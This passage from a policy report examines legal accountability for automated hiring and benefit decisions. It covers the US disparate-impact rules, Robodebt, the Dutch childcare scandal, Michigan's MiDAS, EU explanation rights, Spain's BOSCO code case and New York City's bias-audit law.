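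The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 memo goes further and reinterprets each step of the claim.

| Step | Title VII | The memo's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A particular practice must cause the disparity | Applicants must include specific facts about the cause in their complaint and prove them later |
| Justification | The practice must be job related and consistent with business necessity | It need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose |
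| Alternative | The employer must refuse a less harmful alternative | Applicants must prove that the alternative works as well without extra cost or burden |

In the earlier example, the employer would no longer need records showing that people with recent experience make fewer mistakes. It could say that wanting recent experience is sensible. The women would then have to prove that the skills test was as effective and no more expensive, and they would lose if the cost was reasonably debatable.

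The memo mainly argues that employers who fear lawsuits over statistical disparities will start making decisions by race. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009. A company that adjusts a hiring model to equalise scores between racial groups could likewise be accused of making decisions by race. This is a real risk, but a company can often reduce a disparity without using race in its decisions, for example by removing an irrelevant requirement.

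The memo is less convincing as a reading of the statute. Congress wrote "business necessity", and a practice can be convenient without being necessary. To justify the lower standard, the Office of Legal Counsel relies partly on a 2026 Supreme Court decision about voting districts, not employment. *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, notes that the opinion changes neither Title VII nor existing precedent, so private claims remain available unless courts decide otherwise. The memo also states in a footnote that it does not address age claims, so it does not affect the theory behind the Workday collective action.

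Private plaintiffs can still sue an employer that stops testing its hiring tools, and without test results the employer would find it harder to show that a tool was justified. It would also be less likely to notice a problem before thousands of people had applied. Employers may be tempted to stop testing anyway, because a bad result could become evidence against them.

### State rules

States can still enforce their own discrimination laws. According to Mills, the attorneys general of 14 states said in joint guidance issued on 17 September 2026 that disparate-impact claims remain valid under state and federal law.

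California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment-discrimination regulations, adopted rules on automated decisions that took effect on 1 October 2025. Under them, a company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf, including through software, can be the employer's agent. Employers must keep relevant records for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias and what they did about the results. The rules do not require testing, but an employer that skips it gives up a possible defence.

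Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Employers also may not use ZIP codes as a proxy for such a group, and they must give notice when they use AI for these decisions. Because the law covers discriminatory effects, an applicant does not have to prove that anyone intended the software to discriminate.

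Colorado took a broader approach in a 2024 law that gave both vendors and deployers a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also required deployers to assess a system's effects and tell people when it contributed to a decision against them. In 2025, legislators postponed the law's start date to 30 June 2026 to allow time for changes. Employers there should check for later amendments before relying on the 2024 text.

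Federal officials may still try to override such rules. The 2025 order directs the attorney general to examine whether federal authority displaces state laws on disparate impact, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. Title VII generally leaves state discrimination laws in place unless they require or permit something it forbids. The government could use the memo's reasoning to argue that state rules push employers to adopt racial preferences, but the rules would remain in effect unless a court accepted that argument.

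### What a contract can and cannot shift

Vendors and employers can agree in advance who will pay if an applicant sues. An indemnity clause is one party's promise to cover certain losses of the other, and a liability cap limits how much a party has to pay. If an employer agrees to pay $2 million to settle a claim over a vendor's tool, and the vendor's indemnity is capped at one year's fees of $300,000, the employer must cover the remaining $1.7 million.

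If the employer agreed to cover claims arising from its use of the software, the vendor might ask it to pay for a judgment against the vendor. Mondaq describes a "liability squeeze", in which courts hold vendors more accountable while contracts move the risk to their customers. A small employer that accepts a standard contract may take on much of this risk without being able to inspect the model.

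Applicants have not signed the contract between the employer and the vendor, so they can sue whichever party the law makes liable. The employer cannot defend itself by showing that the vendor agreed to take the blame, and Workday cannot defeat a claim that it is liable as an employer's agent by pointing to a clause that makes customers responsible for every hire. If a court orders the employer to stop using a practice, the employer has to comply even if the vendor pays all the costs. An indemnity from the vendor is also worth little if the vendor goes bankrupt.

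Courts may refuse to enforce some indemnities. In 2010 a federal appeals court would not let a property developer pass its entire liability for inaccessible buildings on to its architect, because that would have weakened the developer's incentive to obey disability and housing law. An employer that tried to pass on its whole liability for discrimination could meet the same objection, although the 2010 case did not involve employment. Without an indemnity clause, the employer may have no federal right to make others share the cost. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that an employer liable under Title VII could not demand a contribution from a union that had helped cause the discrimination.

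The contract between vendor and employer also affects who can get the evidence. Workday's customer agreements restrict its access to applicants' confidential data, and the company cited this as an obstacle to notifying potential members of the age-discrimination collective. The agreements make an exception for court orders, so the restriction did not rule out notice.

Before a dispute arises, an employer should negotiate for the vendor to keep each applicant's score, the version of the model that produced it and the settings in use at the time, and to supply test results for jobs like the employer's own. If the vendor will pay for a lost case but won't disclose how the tool works, the employer may be unable to justify the score in court.

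## Wrongful benefit decisions and who answered for them

When a benefit agency wrongly stops a payment or demands money back, the claimant usually knows which institution did it. It can take far longer to learn which rule caused the mistake, how many other people it affected and who inside the agency knew about it, as in Australia, where this took eight years and a public inquiry.

### How Robodebt turned steady averages into debts

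From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme to find people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. Journalists called it Robodebt. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only a total for a longer period, usually a year. The scheme spread that total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

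Suppose someone earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses their job. They claim benefits from January to June and correctly report that they earned nothing.

| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings per fortnight after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefits | None | Full rate |
| Apparent undeclared earnings | None | A$13,000 over 13 fortnights |

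If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned (a simplification of the real rule), the scheme would calculate a debt of A$6,500 for a person who owes nothing. Averaging works for people with steady pay, but *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, in The Conversation, notes that many benefit recipients don't work standard full-time hours. Students had a particular problem because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

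The department had used averaging before, but only as a last resort. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues worked for the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, and they describe the older process in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*. A compliance officer examined each mismatch and asked the person for payslips. If none arrived, the officer generally used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The officer could average the annual figure only after trying every other way to find the person's actual income.

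Robodebt removed the officer from this process. People had to find their old payslips and enter the figures online, and if they missed the deadline, the software used the average. The department had done about 20,000 manual investigations a year, whereas the new system sent about 20,000 letters a week. Some people had to provide details of earnings from up to six financial years earlier, although nobody had told them to keep payslips for that long. Some former claimants had moved and never received the letter, so they could incur a debt without knowing that the department had asked about their earnings.

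### The warnings about Robodebt

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, raised concerns in late 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. A February 2015 briefing to the minister, Scott Morrison, said the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. This history comes from the Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement, quotes it at length.

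Complaints became public in late 2016, and the Ombudsman opened an investigation in January 2017. The Ombudsman ended it that April, concluding that the scheme was operating lawfully. Meers and colleagues wrote that the debts were accurate decisions, based on the information the department had at the time. They were accurate only in the sense that the software did its sums correctly, because the department's information did not include the fortnightly income on which the benefit legally depended.

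According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. The Royal Commission had found that she did not tell the Ombudsman's staff about the 2014 legal advice. The scheme continued for another two and a half years, even though a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging in individual appeals. It ended two months after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said parts of the process did not comply with the law.

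By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Beach. One was Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne. She told Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) that the benefits office took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She could not afford medical care for her sick daughter at the time.

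### What Australia paid

The government refunded or cancelled the unlawful debts and settled a class action in 2021 for A$112 million. That sum covered interest for people who had paid, as well as their lawyers' costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen. The documents supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office. Claimants must prove that an official acted beyond their powers, knew this or did not care, and knew or did not care that someone would probably suffer harm. Two members of the original class tried to reopen the first settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more. The court approved the deal on 23 June 2026.

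Of that sum, A$475 million is for compensation. People who repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without proving any loss. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them a loss. Anyone in either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. If a Robodebt contributed to someone's death, close relatives can also claim for their own psychiatric illness.

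About 116,000 people had registered for the settlement by March 2026, far fewer than the 433,000 who had received unlawful debts. One objector told the court that many in this group were vulnerable and unlikely to realise they had to register, because the first settlement had not required it. Any compensation left over goes back to the government. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments based on individual assessments should start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

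The settlement means no court will decide whether any official committed misfeasance. Beach thought it would have been easy to hold the government liable for what its officials did, but harder to prove what each official had known. Even if the claimants had won, the government would have paid.

### What happened to the people responsible

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, including Morrison, by then a former prime minister. The anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate. Its commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six but did not fully remove himself from that decision. The body's inspector later found that this was "officer misconduct", according to The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia's anti-corruption body fell*.

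A deputy commissioner led a new investigation and reported in March 2026. She found serious corrupt conduct by Wilson and Mark Withnell, and cleared the other four. Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled Department of Social Services staff while they prepared the Cabinet proposal.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson faces prosecution. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's power to compel answers helped establish what the two had done, but prosecutors cannot use compelled answers against the people who gave them. The Commission concluded that the remaining evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Police might have gathered more usable evidence if they had investigated before the public inquiries, but many of the documents might then have stayed secret for longer.

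The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice about legislation had changed. The anti-corruption body found no corrupt conduct, which left him with no formal penalty. The two findings are compatible, because a minister can fail badly at his job without being corrupt. Canberra Daily reports that the anti-corruption body blamed the departments for his failure to realise that their advice was misleading.

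An inquiry also examined whether officials had broken the public service's code of conduct. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 people had broken it a total of 97 times. Two former heads of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, accounted for 25 of the breaches. Leon's breaches included telling the Ombudsman in March 2019 that the department's legal position was "not uncertain".

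Only four of the 12 still worked in the public service, and the recommended penalties for them were reprimands, fines and demotions. One of the four retired before the penalty could take effect. The other eight must disclose the finding if asked about it when applying for public service jobs in the next five years.

The commission named only the two department heads. It argued that people who would not have been dismissed for their breaches should not lose a later job because of publicity. That is fair to a junior manager who made a moderate mistake. But the inquiry found that some former staff had committed very serious breaches, and an outsider cannot tell who those people were or what they do now.

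### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch tax authority's checks on childcare benefits used a self-learning model. From 2013 it scored applications for the risk of error, and staff checked those with the highest scores. For several years the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch national, which the Dutch data protection authority later ruled unlawful and discriminatory. An Amnesty International investigation in 2021 found that the staff who checked an application were not told why it had received a high score. They could look for mistakes in the file but not judge whether the suspicion was reasonable.

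Officials used the model to help decide whom to investigate, and the recovery rules determined how much a parent could lose. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare. If they could not prove that they had paid their whole share, the tax authority demanded the entire year's benefit back.

Suppose childcare costs €18,000, of which the state pays €15,000 and the parent €3,000, but the parent can prove payments of only €2,500. A proportionate rule would have reduced the benefit by about €417, but the tax authority would have claimed back all €15,000. A careful official reviewing the file would have reached the same result, because the agency treated full recovery as compulsory and the highest administrative court accepted that reading of the law until October 2019. Officials could also label a debt as intentional or grossly negligent, which usually meant the parent could not get an affordable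 payment plan.

van Nispen (2024), who chaired a parliamentary inquiry, quoted a mother named Dulce Gonçalves Tavares in a speech presenting its report. She had received a letter telling her to repay €125,000.

Affected parents and their lawyer, several journalists and two persistent members of parliament exposed the scandal. A junior finance minister resigned over the affair in 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. According to Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's official publications site, the cabinet called this a "black page" in the history of Dutch government. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, only two months before an election, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, returned a year later at the head of a new coalition. Public prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax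 authority.

The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its use of nationality data, and €3.7 million in 2022 for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Because a public body paid these fines to the state, the money stayed within the public budget. But the fines established that the data use was illegal, which helped families more than the payment did.

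*Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") (Tweede Kamer, 2024), the report of a later inquiry by the lower house of parliament, examined two decades of fraud policy. Its first conclusion was that wrong choices in making, applying and changing legislation had laid the basis for much of the misery, which puts parliament among those responsible. The inquiry also warned that another such scandal could happen tomorrow, and Stultiens (2024) reminded the government of this warning eight months later in *Vragen van het lid Stultiens*.

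More than 69,000 people had applied for compensation, and by the end of 2025 the government had assessed nearly all the applications, Officiële bekendmakingen reports. Every parent recognised as a victim receives at least €30,000. About 60% received exactly that, and the average was €40,400, according to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house. It puts total payments at over €1.7 billion, which implies about 42,000 recognised parents.

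A flat minimum payment spares parents from proving every loss to the authority that had disbelieved them. It overpays someone who lost €2,000 and does too little for someone who lost a home, so parents can claim further damages. Some of those claims remain open. The government aims to finish handling objections to the main assessments by the end of 2026. The share of parents who object has fallen from 24% to 17%, according to Officiële bekendmakingen.

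### Automated fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than the Australian or Dutch authorities by letting software make findings of fraud. Its MiDAS system, introduced in October 2013, compared claimants' reports with employers' records and sent the claimant a questionnaire when the two did not match. One question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, the system recorded fraud, and until August 2015 it could do this without anyone at the agency examining the case.

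Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using once they found work. Some mismatches came from spreading a worker's earnings evenly over three months, the same mistake Robodebt made over a longer period. Even a real mismatch does not prove fraud, because fraud requires intent, and failing to answer a questionnaire is poor evidence of intent.

The penalty was four times the overpayment, which also had to be repaid, so someone who had supposedly received $1,000 too much owed $5,000 plus interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

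After claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in 2015, the agency stopped making fully automated findings and began to recheck old ones. It first reviewed 22,427 automated findings and concluded that 93% involved no fraud. A larger review followed:

| How the agency had found fraud | Cases | Share wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
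| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The error rate was about half as high when staff took part. Some of that difference may come from the kinds of cases they handled, and an error rate of 44% would still be unacceptable for an accusation of fraud.

The agency refunded about $21 million. In a separate class action, the state argued for years that people had sued too late and could not claim damages. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process under the state constitution, and the state then agreed to pay $20 million.

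Other claimants sued individual officials and the companies that had supplied or worked on the software. In 2019 a federal appeals court refused, at that stage, to give the officials immunity from a claim that they had taken people's money without a fair hearing. The ruling let the claim continue but did not find anyone liable. The state, the only defendant in the class action, paid the $20 million.

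### Travel records and British child benefit

Parents normally lose UK child benefit if they move abroad or stay away for more than about eight weeks. In 2025 the tax authority, HMRC, began using travel records to find parents who had left the country and not come back. It hoped to save £350 million over five years.

The records were unreliable evidence of where people lived. One parent lost the benefit after missing a flight because their child had an epileptic seizure at check-in, according to Polish Express, a news site that cites The Guardian. Another had gone abroad to collect a husband's remains, and the record did not show the return journey. Families in Northern Ireland who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin also appeared not to have returned.

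HMRC stopped payments for 23,794 parents. Later checks found that 17,048 were entitled to the money and just over 1,100 were not, while more than 5,500 cases remained unresolved. Among the resolved cases, about 94% of the suspensions were wrong. Even if every parent whose case is unresolved proves ineligible, 72% of all suspensions were wrong.

The Guardian reported that HMRC had used a check against payroll records in a pilot but then dropped it. HMRC already held these records, which could show that a parent was paid every month by a British employer and so had probably not emigrated. Without the check, HMRC stopped the benefit and asked parents to prove where they lived. It later apologised, restored the check and said it would give parents a month to respond before stopping their money.

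A few missed payments are much less severe than a €125,000 debt, and HMRC corrected the process within months. But the first check it dropped was the one that took the least work. Matching a name to a payslip takes the agency far less work than reading a letter from a parent, and it requires nothing from the parent.

### South Africa's relief grant

In South Africa, people whom the system wrongly excluded may never have received a payment. The government created the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. The grant now pays R370 (about US$23) a month. Regulations in April 2022 made applications online-only and relied on automatic checks of applicants' bank accounts and government databases.

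The legal scholar Gaffley describes two faults in these checks. They treated any bank deposit as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. Some databases were also out of date, so an unemployed person could appear to have a job. In many cases the regulations treated the automated result as final, and applicants could appeal only online.

The grant reached 16 million people at its start but only 5.6 million by 2022. The government had estimated the target group at 18.3 million. Gaffley attributes the fall in recipients to the new application process, but the 2022 regulations also lowered the income limit, so the new process may not explain all of it. Nobody has a reliable count of how many people qualified but were refused, partly because people who could not get online left no application to recheck.

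The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations in 2023. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of them unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and as of August 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal had not yet heard the case. Under South African law an appeal normally suspends the order, so the government has not yet had to change how it treats applicants.

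### Who bore the consequences

| Case | What triggered the harm | What the institution has paid | What happened to individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Annual income spread evenly over fortnights | Refunds, plus settlements of up to A$660.5 million | Two corruption findings and a few workplace penalties, but no prosecutions |
| Dutch childcare benefit | A risk model, group investigations and all-or-nothing recovery | More than €1.7 billion | The cabinet resigned, but prosecutors opened no criminal investigation |
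| MiDAS | A mismatch and an unanswered questionnaire | About $21 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement | Claimants sued officials and vendors |
| UK child benefit | A departure with no recorded return | Restored payments | No reported penalty |
| South African grant | A bank deposit or an outdated record | Nothing so far under the ruling, which is under appeal | No reported penalty |

Only the Dutch authority used a model that learned from data, and the authority's recovery rules caused much of the harm. The other systems depended largely on rules that a person could write in a sentence. A requirement to explain complex models would not have prevented Robodebt, because simple arithmetic could have shown why its averaging failed. Because the method was simple, lawyers could later demonstrate the fault without access to any code.

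In every case, the claimant had to disprove what the agency had assumed, often with evidence that was hard to get. Australians needed old payslips, Dutch parents needed proof of every contribution, and British parents had to show that they had returned home. Much of the saving came from shifting this work to claimants. The Australian department expected to carry out about 783,000 assessments in 2016–17, which would have needed about 900 full-time staff if an officer had spent two hours on each. The scheme's budget left out the hours that claimants spent on the same work, which is partly why it looked cheap.

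Institutions paid out more often than individual officials were held accountable, because it is easier to prove that a decision was unlawful than to prove what one official knew. Long inquiries also make it harder to hold officials accountable. By the time the Australian inquiries finished, two-thirds of the officials who had broken the code of conduct had left the public service. Parliament changed the law in August 2024 to make clear that the public service commissioner could investigate former department heads, but the commissioner still could not penalise them.

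Robodebt was the main part of a package that ministers expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The government refunded the money it had taken, and taxpayers then funded up to A$660.5 million in settlements, to which the ministers and senior officials who had promised the savings contributed nothing.

More severe personal penalties could make officials hide mistakes, especially where many people contributed to a decision. In its Robodebt findings, the Australian Public Service Commission sensibly faulted officials for ignoring legal doubts, misleading ministers and withholding documents from the Ombudsman, but faulted nobody for proposing the idea behind the scheme. Under that standard, officials should have little to fear from reporting an error early. Those who conceal errors should not be able to avoid penalties by retiring.

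## Finding out, contesting and auditing

To challenge a score, a person has to know it exists, find out what produced it, correct any mistake and reach someone who can change the outcome. Claimants whose payments stop know that something has happened, but a job applicant ranked 900th may never learn that software did the ranking.

### What a person needs to challenge a decision

| What the person needs | What EU law offers | How it can fail |
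|---|---|---|
| Notice that software was involved | The GDPR requires it for solely automated decisions, and the AI Act will require it for listed high-risk uses | The institution says a person decided and gives no notice |
| Reasons | A right to an explanation | The explanation is too vague or comes too late |
| Correct data | Rights to see and correct personal data | The data are accurate, but the system misread them |
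| Someone who can change the result | Human intervention in automated decisions, and ordinary appeals | The person who replies has no power to reverse the decision |

Suppose the woman whose benefit stopped over a loan repayment lived in the EU and asked for her data. Her file would show the £1,800 correctly, but the model wrongly labelled it "undeclared earnings". She could ask to see that label, because personal data include what an organisation generates about someone. But getting an inference corrected is harder than correcting a misspelt address, so she would probably need to appeal under benefit law.

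She might also have to wait for an answer. The GDPR gives an organisation one month to respond to a request, and two more if the request is complex, but her rent is due sooner. She has a much better chance of preventing the harm if the agency explains its suspicion before it stops her payments.

### The refused phone contract

The leading EU judgment on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman named only as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

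Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain further, and the company refused, citing trade secrets. An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the company had already said enough. CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said CK needed her own data, the formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To check these, CK would also need a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers.

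The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. The company could not meet this duty by sending a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation, since neither would be concise and intelligible. The complexity of its system did not excuse it from explaining. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

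That kind of explanation can be very useful. A woman who is told "If we had treated the £1,800 as a loan repayment, the system would not have proposed stopping your benefit" knows which document to send. It works less well for a ranking. An employer might truthfully tell an applicant that two more years of experience would have raised their score from 0.48 to 0.53, but this is almost useless if the recruiter read only applications scoring above 0.80. The employer should also give the lowest score among the applications it read.

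An organisation can also choose the least embarrassing of several true explanations. It might mention the applicant's experience and leave out a career break that counted against them just as much. The applicant could not tell that anything was missing, which is why CK's expert wanted other people's scores.

The court ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. CK might still never see the formula, but the company can no longer decide that alone.

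The weakness of this process is the time and expertise it takes. More than five years passed between the 2019 ruling and the Court of Justice's answer, and the case then had to go back to the court in Vienna. Few people would fight that long over a phone contract, or could wait that long if the dispute were about their rent.

### What Article 86 adds

The right to an explanation recognised in the CK judgment applies to solely automated decisions, including scores that count as decisions under the SCHUFA judgment. If a caseworker really considers the file, the person affected may not have this right, even though the score influenced the caseworker. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap.

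| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones with significant effects | Significant, harmful ones based on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a person made them |
| Who must explain | The organisation that controls the data processing | The deployer |
| What it must explain | How it used the person's data to reach the result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

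Article 86 would require an employer to explain what part a match score played in a decision, even if a recruiter had read the application. The duty falls on the employer, which may not know how the vendor's model works, so an employer that buys such a tool should make the vendor promise to supply explanations. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation.

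It may not help someone whom a fraud model selected for a check, because the high-risk list may not cover such models. People probably cannot rely on it before December 2027 in any case, because it depends on the high-risk classification, which legislators postponed.

### Spain's BOSCO case

An explanation given to one person may not reveal a mistake that affects everyone in the same situation. Outsiders may need the program itself to find such a mistake. Civio, a Spanish non-profit that monitors public institutions, spent almost seven years trying to get the code of a program called BOSCO.

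BOSCO checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. The rules at issue in the case gave vulnerable households 35% off and severely vulnerable ones 50%. The electricity company enters the household's details, and BOSCO compares them with official records and reports whether the household qualifies. The company has to follow the result. BOSCO gives a reason for a refusal only when it could not complete the check. Civio said that BOSCO had wrongly refused widows and had demanded consent from large families when the rules did not require it.

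In 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release BOSCO's technical specification and test results, but not its source code. Two courts agreed with the council. On 11 September 2025 Spain's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo, overruled them and ordered the government to give Civio the code (*Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025).

| Objection to releasing the code | The court's answer |
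|---|---|
| The state owns the copyright | It wrote the program to carry out a public duty, not to compete in a market, so copyright has less to protect |
| Attackers could exploit weaknesses | This is true of all software, so accepting it would end the right of access. Outside experts can also find weaknesses and help fix them |
| Attackers could reach personal data | The code contains no personal data, and the government had not described the risk precisely enough |
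| Disclosure would harm inspections | The lower court had not explained why this applied |

The judges also noted that Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app. They thought a description of how BOSCO works was not enough, because nobody could use it to check whether the program's instructions matched the law.

The court said that transparency may sometimes require access to source code, but that an agency could impose conditions such as confidentiality or a ban on sharing. Strict confidentiality would protect the state's copyright, but it would stop other researchers from checking Civio's conclusions.

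Source code is especially informative for a program like BOSCO, because people wrote its rules. The code that trains a statistical model may reveal little about whom the model flags. Lighthouse Reports could test Rotterdam's welfare model only because it had the finished model and the training data as well as the code. Even with BOSCO, a widow could not learn from the code alone which record led to her refusal.

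### Does disclosure help fraudsters?

Agencies often say that people will evade a fraud model if they know how it works. This concern hardly applies to BOSCO, because the law already sets out who qualifies. It applies more to a model that chooses which claims to check. If an agency reveals that it never examines expenses below €200, a dishonest claimant can submit several claims for €199.

Other factors are harder to manipulate. France's family-benefit agency publishes the weights in its model, which include a partner without a job and a child over 19. A claimant could lie about these, but the lie might change the benefit or conflict with another record. Most of the checks the model prompts find no fraud. People who make honest mistakes might make fewer if they knew which changes in income or household most often led to errors.

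An agency can therefore publish the factors, the error rates and the results for different groups while keeping a few details secret, such as an exact cut-off that people could easily stay below. It should have to give an independent body specific reasons for each detail it withholds. The French agency could help settle the wider argument about secrecy by reporting whether its checks find less fraud now that the weights are public. If detection fell sharply, and nothing else had changed, other agencies would have a better case for secrecy.

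### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool and must not have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, although one of the two usually pays for the audit.

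The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The employer must publish a summary with the audit date, the data source, the number of people assessed and the results. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice has to explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

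The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure could help an applicant who sues for discrimination. Fines range from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones.

The employer also decides whether its tool is covered. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters weigh the score equally with other factors can conclude that it needs no audit.

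For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not say how many of the other employers had broken the law, because an employer with no report might not use a tool the law covers, might have decided that the law did not apply, or might have ignored it. An applicant can therefore infer almost nothing from a missing report.

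In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its law on automated hiring tools. The city's consumer and worker protection department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years, and 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right department. The auditors found at least 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the department had found one problem. Relying on complaints was always likely to fail, because applicants cannot complain about a tool they don't know an employer used.

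### What the required ratio misses

Even perfect compliance would leave many problems undetected. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and a recruiter reads the 50 highest-scoring applications.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 250 | 250 | 1.0 |
| Among the 50 the recruiter reads | 45 | 5 | 0.11 |

The published ratio for this scoring tool would be 1.0, because the law's test compares groups at the middle of the ranking. The employer should also compare the groups at the point where the recruiter stops reading.

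The ratio also cannot show whether the tool selected the right people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 in each group could do the job well. The tool recommends 30 men, all qualified, and 30 women, only 10 of them qualified. The selection rates are equal, but the tool has missed 10 qualified men and 30 qualified women. To detect this, an auditor would need evidence of who could do the job, which the law does not require.

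The law does not require results by age or disability either. Age would be fairly easy to add if employers collected it. Disability is harder, because many people do not disclose it and an average can hide a serious problem for a small group. Interview software might work well for wheelchair users and fail almost everyone with a stammer. Testing the software with people who stammer would reveal the problem much sooner than waiting for enough of them to appear in the statistics.

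### Registers and impact assessments

Public registers help people find out which systems a government uses. The Dutch register opened in December 2022 as a voluntary scheme for national and local bodies and had several hundred entries by the end of 2024. An entry can be quite informative. The one for Amsterdam's Smart Check, for example, explained which employee did what after the model flagged an application.

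In 2024 the UK made it compulsory for central government departments to publish records of such systems, through policy rather than legislation. *Use of AI in Government* (Public Accounts Committee, 2025), a report by the group of MPs who examine public spending, counted only 33 published records by January 2025. This slow start suggests that the duty had little force. The register would be more reliable if departments could not start using a system until they had published its record. Even then, claimants could learn only that a department has a fraud model, and would still not know whether it had flagged them.

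Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who might be harmed and how, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how they will handle complaints. They must then notify a regulator. A city council that uses such a system to screen job applicants must do this assessment, but most private employers don't have to. Legislators postponed this duty along with the other high-risk rules.

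The deployer writes its own assessment and can proceed without anyone's approval. A test before launch can also miss problems that appear later, as happened with Amsterdam's Smart Check. The Act requires deployers to update an outdated assessment, but they will notice that it is outdated only if they keep measuring results.

### Random samples as an audit

Neither Local Law 144 nor Article 27 requires an institution to check a random sample of the people its software passed over. Such a check would show how many errors the institution misses.

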